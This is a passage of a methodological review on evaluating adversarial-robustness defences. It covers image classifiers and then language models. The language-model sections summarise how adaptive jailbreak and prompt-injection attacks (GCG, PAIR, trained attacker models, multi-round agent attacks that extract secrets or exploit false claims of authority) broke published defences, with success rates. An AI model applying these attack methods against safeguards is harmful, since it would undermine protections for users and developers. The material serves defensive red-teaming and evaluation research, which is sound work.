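| k-Winners Take All, adversarially trained | gradients that jump between nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
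| Error-correcting codes | not adapted to the defence | 57% | 5% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | ignored the random mixing of images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | tried to fool every detector at once | 30% | 11% |

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree. Its inventors tested it with several nearly identical attacks, each taking ten steps of size ε/10, so an attack could reach the perturbation limit ε only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different attack succeeded on the remaining images.

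Running the attack for more steps would not have fixed every evaluation. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an input and flags it if the logits change unusually. Standard attacks produce images that are either more or less sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, and the detector can flag both. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore end at an image the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. This lowered accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise lowered it to zero.

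Some defences reduced robustness when developers combined them with adversarial training. The k-Winners Take All network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, was less robust than a model that used adversarial training alone. So was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used to train ME-Net missed the strongest adversarial examples, as the attack used to train thermometer-encoded models had.

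Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed attack can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The rounding classifier described earlier, for example, stops PGD but isn't robust. An attack is therefore strong only relative to a particular model, and a developer who adds a component to the model has to check the attack again. They also advise keeping attacks simple, since each extra step in an attack can introduce an error.

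### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, deals with this by limiting which models it accepts. Under the rules in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a model's gradients must not generally be zero, its output must not depend on chance, and it must not run an optimisation for each input. These rules exclude most of the defences for which AutoAttack is known to be unreliable. They also exclude the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which is randomised, so its AutoAttack score was never comparable with the scores on the leaderboard.

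The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and invite outsiders to submit better attacks. If an outside attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the organisers add that result to the leaderboard. A separate column gives the model's lowest accuracy across AutoAttack and all other evaluations.

AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks left. Croce and colleagues added the warning because Square Attack succeeded against k-Winners Take All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack left the defence with 18.50% robust accuracy, and running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts lowered that to 7.40%. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2021, the defence was the only entry with a warning.

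The warning appears only if Square Attack, which uses random search, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so a defence that hinders both kinds of attack equally won't trigger it. Random noise can hinder both, which is one reason for the rule against randomised models.

### Searching for an adapted attack

Adapting an attack by hand takes time and skill, so Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their tool, A³, chooses from eight basic attacks, their settings and a range of loss functions. It can also remove a layer from the model or replace that layer on the backward pass, as BPDA does.

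A³ first looks for the version of the model that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. The next search uses only the images on which that attack failed, and the final sequence usually contains three attacks. A³ makes the adversarial examples on the altered model but counts them only if they fool the original.

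On ten of 24 defences, this produced adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did. On the others the two were about equally strong, but the attacks A³ found were typically twice as fast. These are four of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | A³, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% | not run |
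| Guo and colleagues, input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | not run |
| k-Winners Take All, adversarially trained | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Stutz and colleagues, detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |

The first and last rows use a budget of about 8/255, and the other two use 4/255.

On all five leaderboard models that used adversarial training, A³ came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. This supports using AutoAttack to choose among ordinary adversarially trained models, though Yao and colleagues point out that their search found only variations of APGD for these models. A completely different kind of attack might do better.

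The third row shows that an automated search can miss a much stronger attack if its time limit is too short. With its normal limit of at most three seconds per image for each attack, A³ seemed to confirm AutoAttack's result. With a limit of 30 seconds, it found an attack that lowered accuracy by another 46 points. That attack took 38 hours to run on one graphics card, and the search for it took 26 hours. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if both stop too early. A³ also can't produce a new kind of attack. It left 3.07% accuracy on a detector that Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to zero with an attack designed by hand.

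### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can also check whether the attack behaves as a working attack should. Carlini and colleagues collected such checks in their 2019 guide, most of which follow from simple logic.

A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so the attack should succeed at least as often. With no limit, it should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. The original evaluation of the error-correcting-code defence in the earlier table fails this check. It reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any image grey.

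Once an attack runs for enough steps, adding more should not change the defence's measured accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether accuracy falls further. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million. Even after an attack converges, a different loss function or starting point might still lower accuracy.

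Gradient attacks should usually beat black-box ones, since the attacker knows more about the model. Evaluators should compare them image by image, because average success rates can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Random guessing is a useful black-box attack for this check. If thousands of random changes to an image include an adversarial example that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs improving.

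Evaluators can also test the attack by changing the defence. For a randomised model, they can fix the random noise and attack that version. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Another check is to remove the parts meant to provide robustness and see whether the attack then succeeds.

Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would pass these checks and that some of the strongest known defences don't meet all of them.

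Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned several of the checks into automatic measurements in *Indicators of Attack Failure*:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | average the gradients |
| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point | keep the best point |
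| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total change in loss | more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the example fools a simplified model but not the real one | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

The third indicator detects a programming error that makes an attack return the last point it tried, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Four widely used software libraries had versions of PGD with this error. In the original evaluation of k-Winners Take All, the error discarded successful attacks on 23% of images.

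Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong or suspect, and at least one indicator triggered for each. After they repaired the evaluations, robust accuracy fell from between 32% and 95% to at most 9% on all seven. No indicator triggered for two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

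They then tested six newer defences with APGD. The unconstrained attack failed on some images for every model, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. Yao and colleagues tested four of the same defences, and their results suggest that such failures don't always mean a stronger attack would lower accuracy much. For the detector by Stutz and colleagues, where the unconstrained attack had failed on all ten images, the larger search lowered accuracy by 51 points. For the three adversarially trained models, by Carmon, Sehwag and Wu and their colleagues, the unconstrained attack had failed on three or four images in ten, but A³ ended within 0.03 points of AutoAttack. This may be because an unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, well outside the 8/255 budget.

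If no indicator triggers, Pintor and colleagues say, a better attack may still exist. The indicators detect only known kinds of failure.

### What the path of an attack can show

PGD changes the input at each step to raise the loss, so the loss should mostly rise. A loss that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too large or the gradients are misleading. A smooth rise doesn't show how robust the model is.

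Durgule (2026) recorded the full path of PGD-20 on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. One network had been adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.2, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Measurement | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |
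| Gradient similarity at the first step, ε = 0.1 | 0.758 | 0.198 |

The two networks had similar loss curves, ending at mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that networks with such similar curves can differ by 60 points in robustness. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, while the 60-point difference is at ε = 0.2. One would expect similar curves from networks that are about equally robust at the budget tested.

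The gradient result is more informative: Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, and the network with the lower similarity was slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2. A sudden loss of gradient alignment during FGSM training accompanies catastrophic overfitting, as described earlier, but low alignment in a finished model doesn't prove that its robustness is false. Durgule tested no defence with obfuscated gradients, so his results don't show how well these measurements would detect one.

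A stronger attack can also do less damage than a weaker one when nothing is wrong with the gradients. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) tested object detectors built from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of one detector, EMS-YOLO, from 0.528 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 100 steps of APGD lowered it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were informative, although such a result would normally suggest that they were obfuscated.

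This may be because both attacks were designed to lower the detector's total confidence, while the evaluation measured accuracy. APGD lowered confidence more, removing 89% of the detections, compared with 29% for PGD. But PGD left many confident detections in the wrong places, which hurt accuracy slightly more. An evaluator who sees a stronger attack do worse should therefore check what the attack is maximising before attributing the result to the model.

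### Planting an adversarial example

An attack may find no adversarial examples because it missed them or because none exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove this uncertainty in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists.

One test replaces only the last layer of the defended network. For each test image, the evaluator draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge, passes them through the remaining layers, and trains a new last layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in one class and the edge points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the original image. If it doesn't, that image is skipped. The evaluator then runs the attack being checked on the altered network and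 counts how often it finds an adversarial example, which a sound attack should do nearly every time.

Passing the test means little if random guessing often finds the planted examples, so the test also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. It scales the new layer's outputs to the same range as the original logits, so that an attack that fails on very large or small logits will fail here too.

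Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example must escape detection, and in the second, the attacker must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version by luck, but it should fail the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it on eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The attacks that broke these defences passed the test.

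Zhang and colleagues report that the original evaluation code for Ensemble everything everywhere found the planted example only 60% of the time. The defence's developers could have run this test before publishing, even without knowing how to build a better attack.

An evaluation that fails the test is unreliable, though the defence may still be robust. Passing shows that the attack can find the planted examples, but real ones may be harder to find. The test also replaces the original last layer with a new one, so it can miss a problem that the original layer causes. The test suits most classifiers, but some, such as those that classify images with a generative model, would need a different version.

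### Proof from the other side

Verification can settle the question by proving that no permitted change fools the model. A very small network shows how it works. It has one input $x$ and one hidden unit:

$$s(x) = 1 - 0.5x - 4\max(0,\,-x - 0.5)$$

The original input is $x = 0$, and the answer is correct when the score $s$ is positive. The hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Here it is off when $x$ is above −0.5 and on when $x$ is below it.

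In each state the score is a straight line, $1 - 0.5x$ when the unit is off and $3 + 3.5x$ when it is on. A straight line has its lowest value at one end, so checking the ends of both lines gives the exact answer. A quicker method lets $x$ and the hidden unit take their worst values separately, even though they can't do so at the same time. This gives a lower bound of $3 - 4.5\epsilon$ for any budget above 0.5:

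| Budget ε | Score after PGD from 0 | True lowest score | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

At 0.6, the quick bound proves that the network is robust. At 0.75, the network is still robust, but the quick bound can't prove it. At 1, the network is not robust, but PGD misses the adversarial example. If a test set had one input of each kind, PGD would give a robust accuracy of 100%, the quick bound would guarantee at least 33%, and the true value would be 67%.

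At a budget of 1, PGD started from 0 passes most of the earlier checks. The loss rises at every step until the attack reaches the edge of the permitted range, more steps change nothing, the first-order stationary condition is zero, and the attack succeeds when the budget is large enough. Random starts would help, because PGD finds the adversarial example from any start below −0.5. Those starts make up a quarter of the permitted range, so ten random starts would all miss the example about 6% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the useful starting region could be far smaller.

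Exact verification quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, because each ReLU can be on or off. Twenty ReLUs have about a million combinations, and ordinary image classifiers have many thousands of ReLUs. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster methods can compute a lower bound for larger networks, but the bound is often far below the true value. RobustBench therefore reports only accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof covers only the inputs the evaluator checked.

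When a model's proven accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, the evaluator can stop looking for a better attack. For the MNIST model from the first section, no attack within the budget could lower AutoAttack's result by more than 0.64 points. Proofs can also settle a choice between configurations when the two figures are further apart. If one configuration's proven accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack on the same inputs, the first is more robust on those inputs, however weak the attack was.

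## Does the same problem arise in defences for language models?

Developers of language-model defences also tune against weak attacks, and their published final tests are often weak too. Most of these defences target either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in material it reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

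### What changes with text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. A gradient can suggest a small change to a token's internal representation, but the result usually matches no token. FGSM and PGD therefore don't carry over directly, and the best-known gradient attack on text, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), takes far more computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that GCG usually makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one short string of tokens. That is more than 30 times as many as AutoAttack needs for an image.

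Researchers also have no agreed equivalent of ε for prompts. Two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and changing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning. Researchers instead limit the number of added tokens, the number of attempts or the attacker's computation. Because they choose different limits, success rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

A test image comes with a correct label, so anyone can check whether an attack worked. Deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Measured robustness is then no longer an upper bound on true robustness, because the judge may count harmless answers as successful attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one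 success, even if all the answers are harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors on jailbreaks of four open models. People reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and labelled only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The selection makes judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, since it contains only responses that one judge had already flagged. But on one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because a program can check whether an agent sent the email or revealed the password.

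There is still no low-compute attack on language models that is as reliable as PGD is on images. Nasr and colleagues say that their own automated attacks also lack this reliability. On a subset of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

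Nasr and colleagues conclude that passing an evaluation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They warn that their success rates are not comparable across defences, because they mostly kept the test from each defence's original paper. The results therefore show how large the overestimates were, but not whether a weak attack would have ranked the defences correctly.

### Ranking models with a quick test

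In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 small open models. Their strong attack combined six published attacks and made 727 attempts on each of 300 harmful requests. It took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100. Their simplest weak attack sent the request unaltered and took about a second.

Across six model families, the two attacks' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.94. The unaltered requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the strong attack almost always broke. Testing with unaltered requests therefore greatly overestimated robustness but still ranked the models well. Presumably, a model that sometimes complies with a plain request is also easy to break with a stronger attack.

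This method needs enough requests to detect rare compliance. If a model complies with 1% of plain harmful requests, a test of 50 requests has a 61% chance of recording no compliance, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. Beyer and colleagues found that with fewer than 50 requests, an attack on the model's internal representation of the text ranked the models better.

They also tested a tuning decision, the number of training steps for Circuit Breakers, a defence that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its own harmful answers. For Llama-3-8B, with between 1 and 300 steps, the success of the weak attack (plain requests) generally rose and fell with that of the strong one, so a developer could have used plain requests to compare the settings.

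However, Beyer and colleagues did not adapt the strong attack in this study to any defence, but ran its six components with their recommended settings. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers. If it would also break every defence setting in the comparison, the ranking of those settings is irrelevant to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Rankings under adapted attacks

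An adapted attack can leave the ranking of defences unchanged even when it lowers their measured robustness. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), fixed prompts succeeded on 33 of 100 harmful requests against an undefended model and on 11 against the layered defence. An attacker with ten attempts, who adapted to the model's replies, succeeded on 72 and 48 respectively. Most of the increase came from the repeated attempts, since an attacker who never saw the replies still succeeded on 70 and 41.

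*SecOPD* (2026) compares prompt-injection defences under a fixed attack, a basic adaptive attack, and an attacker model trained separately against each defence. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Defence | Fixed | Basic adaptive | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

SecOPD did better than Meta-SecAlign under all three attacks, so a developer choosing on security alone would have made the right choice with any of them. But the two defences were only 5.3 points apart under the basic adaptive attack, compared with 85 points under the trained attacker. A developer who used the basic attack might have accepted Meta-SecAlign for a small advantage in speed or usefulness. That attack also did worse than the fixed one against Meta-SecAlign, a sign that it was weak. AI agents now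 devise stronger test attacks too. *Claudini* (March 2026) reports one that succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

Differences in the test cases can exaggerate the gap between attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest success rate against each defence on Qwen3-4B and averaged these rates across the defences. The average rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40, drawn from a subset selected as vulnerable, so some of the 20-point rise may come from the selection.

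On newer models, fixed attacks may fail so often that they can't be used to rank defences. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the original prompt-injection cases never succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a defence called PromptArmor and 20% with one called MELON. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the increase with MELON may be a single case.

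*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found something similar for jailbreaks. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, attacks that only disguised the request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against a later release of Fable 5. Attacks that only disguise the request succeed so rarely that they could hardly have revealed the increase between the two releases of Fable 5.

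An attack that uses more computation isn't necessarily stronger. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The guard reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against it 19% of the time. A developer who had tuned only against the first attack would have thought the guard would stop nearly all attacks.

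### Training on shorter attacks

A weak attack may do less harm in training, depending on what makes it weak. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied jailbreaks that append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Longer suffixes give the attacker more freedom but take more time and memory to generate. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes with length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

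Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. A linear transformer with one layer sees $N$ examples of a linear regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker appends more examples and may shift the input values of each by a limited distance. If the model trains with $M_{\text{train}}$ appended examples and faces $M_{\text{test}}$ in the test, its expected error under attack is at most

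$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of input values in each example and $O$ hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack lengths, through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ raised to the fourth power. Doubling the training length therefore allows an attack four times as long without raising the bound. Training at length 10 and testing at length 30 gives a ratio of 0.55, and so does training at 20 and testing at 120.

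The square-root rule stops the last term from growing as attacks get longer, but the term can still be large. With $N = 100$ and a test length of 100, the expression inside the last term is 10,000 for a training length of 10 and 1 for a training length of 100. Longer training attacks still give a better bound, and the rule only describes how fast the training length has to grow.

The proof also assumes that the weights start in a particular form, that training continues indefinitely, that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt, and that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse. Fu and colleagues argue that changing tokens in a real prompt resembles shifting these examples, but the proof doesn't cover real language models.

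They therefore also ran experiments on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model against GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, teaching it to refuse the attacked requests while still answering ordinary ones. They then attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. That gave 48 combinations of training and attack length for each model and attack.

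When the test attack was also GCG, its success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. These results support the practical claim better than the exact square root, because the success rate of any attack that works more often with longer test suffixes and less often after training on longer suffixes would probably correlate with this ratio and with similar ones.

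The relation was weaker for suffix attacks that the models had not been trained against. On Llama-3-8B, none of the correlations for the four other suffix attacks was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues explain that for two of these, training had reduced success nearly to zero on most models, so it varied little between them. For the other two, they suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well.

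They also tried two jailbreaks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Training suffix | Training time | PAIR success | DeepInception success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 76% |
| 5 tokens | 10.2 hours | 53% | 39% |
| 10 tokens | 11.3 hours | 48% | 15% |
| 20 tokens | 13.8 hours | 42% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 20.4 hours | 55% | 0% |

Training on 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones saved about a third of the training time without weakening the defence against either attack. But PAIR still succeeded 42% of the time, and training on longer suffixes didn't lower that rate. A short suffix is a smaller version of the attack that the model will face, and GCG still takes many steps to find it, whereas the one-step attacks that cause catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers barely search. Shortening the suffix seems a fairly safe way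 to save computation if the developer expects attacks with longer suffixes, but the result is little evidence about other kinds of jailbreak.

### Success as a function of computation

A single success rate also hides how much work the attacker had to do. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot risk against the attacker's computation. For each limit $\lambda$ on the number of attempts, they record the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computation used per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. The computation needed for 50% success is

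$$C_{0.5} = \min_\lambda\big\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\}$$

and it is infinite if the attack never reaches 50% within the limit of ten attempts. They measure computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

An attack based on ready-made templates succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and on 94% against the version with 7 billion. The success rates are close, but reaching 50% success took 8.2 TFLOPs for the small model and 22.8 for the large one. Part of this difference comes from model size, not resistance, because a reply of the same length takes about 14 times as much computation on the larger model. An attacker who uses a hosted model also doesn't perform that computation. The TFLOPs measure is easier to interpret for models of the same size.

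Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared such models, using templates, PAIR (in which another model rewrites the prompt) and GCG. Three of the models are successive training stages of Tulu 3, with eight billion parameters, and the other two are versions of Qwen3 with four billion. The success rates after ten attempts were:

| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 31% |
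| Tulu 3, preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu 3, final reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

The Tulu 3 stages rank in the same order under all three attacks. A developer could have chosen among the stages with the template attack, which used the least computation, and would have found that the later stages were less robust.

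On Qwen3-4B, the template attack's success rate was 3 points lower against the safety-trained version than against the other version, but GCG's was 31 points higher, almost double. A developer who chose the safety-trained version because of the template results would therefore have a model more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which used natural-language prompts, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. GCG needed the most computation and had the lowest success rate on every model in the table, so it isn't the stronger attack overall, and testing with it alone would also mislead the developer.

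The ranking of two models can reverse even as a single attack continues. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B was more robust than the safety-trained version when the attacker had little computation, but less robust when the attacker had more. A developer who stopped the attack early would have chosen the original, which did 23 points worse after ten attempts. None of the three attacks was adapted to a defence, and a language model judged the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

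Gradient attacks on image classifiers usually stop improving after enough steps. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that attack success against language models rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, even after adversarial training. They worked mostly with models fine-tuned as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam, so they could check each success against a correct label. For every model size they studied, attack success increased if the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation. Because there is no clear plateau, a developer's choice of when to stop the attack is partly arbitrary.

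### Later rounds

The number of rounds matters as much in tests of agents, which use tools and act for a user. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Each attacker faced each defender five times in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. A program judged most outcomes by fixed rules, such as checking whether the reply contained a password.

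| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for the later rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no difference between the three models. Success was still rising at round 15, so the later figures are not final.

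In this benchmark, the attackers needed to learn from the replies. In three scenarios, an attacker who remembered earlier rounds won 13 of 36 contests, while one without this memory won none, although both had 15 attempts. Against the layered jailbreak defence, by contrast, repetition alone produced most of the increase. Developers therefore can't assume that repeating a fixed attack is a good substitute for an adaptive one.

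The average also hides the models' opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got a secret out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a false claim of authority in 26 of 60 contests, compared with none for Opus and 1 for GPT-5.4. Someone choosing a model using only one of these scenarios could find either Opus or Gemini the worst, depending on the scenario.

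Saved attacks were a poor replacement for new ones. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in 11.8% against the other two. A test set collected from attacks on one model will therefore tend to make a different model look safer, even if it has just as many weaknesses of its own.

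### Limiting what an agent can do

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to detect bad instructions or make a model resist them. Others assume that the model may follow such instructions and restrict the actions it can take. They check each tool call against fixed rules outside the model, for example before an agent sends money or posts a message. An attacker then has to persuade the model and also get a harmful action past the rules.

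By June 2026, developers had mostly tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Progent, with an attack aimed at the language model that writes its rules. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and ran the whole experiment three times:

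| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was not very strong. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, possibly because the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to comply. An attacker who used the better attack in each application would have an average success rate of 4.8%. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the injected instructions there even without a defence. Progent's developers had also tried adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

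Narisetty and colleagues did not test Progent against an optimised attack with access to the model's gradients, or against one that causes harm using only actions that the rules permit. They also leave open whether Progent would do as well with a more capable agent. CaMeL, a similar defence that tracks where data came from, has leaks that its developers demonstrated. Neither defence stops an injection whose only aim is to make the agent give the user a misleading summary.

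Progent also made the agent less useful. It reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but a utility score of only 27.5%. PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and had a utility score of 90%.

A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found no measurable security gain from Progent or a simplified version of CaMeL when agents ran commands directly on a computer. Both defences had been adapted for that setting, and the paper doesn't extend the finding to the original systems.

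## Should the strong attack be kept out of tuning even when it is affordable?

A developer who has enough compute to run a strong attack should usually use it before making the final choice, because weak attacks sometimes favour models that only appear robust. But once the developer has used a score to choose a model, that score is no longer independent evidence about the model. The final test therefore needs a further attack that was not used in the choice.

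### What new images can't correct

Machine-learning developers already hold out test images for a similar reason. Whoever picks the best of many models on validation images picks partly for luck, and new images remove the luck. A score under attack has a second source of error. For configuration $h$, let $T(h)$ be the true robust accuracy, $o(h)$ the model's obscurity to the strong attack (the share of images on which that attack misses an existing adversarial example), and $n(h)$ the random error from testing a limited number of images. The measured accuracy is

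$$S(h) = T(h) + o(h) + n(h)$$

Choosing the highest $S$ favours a high $T$, but also a high $o$ and a high $n$.

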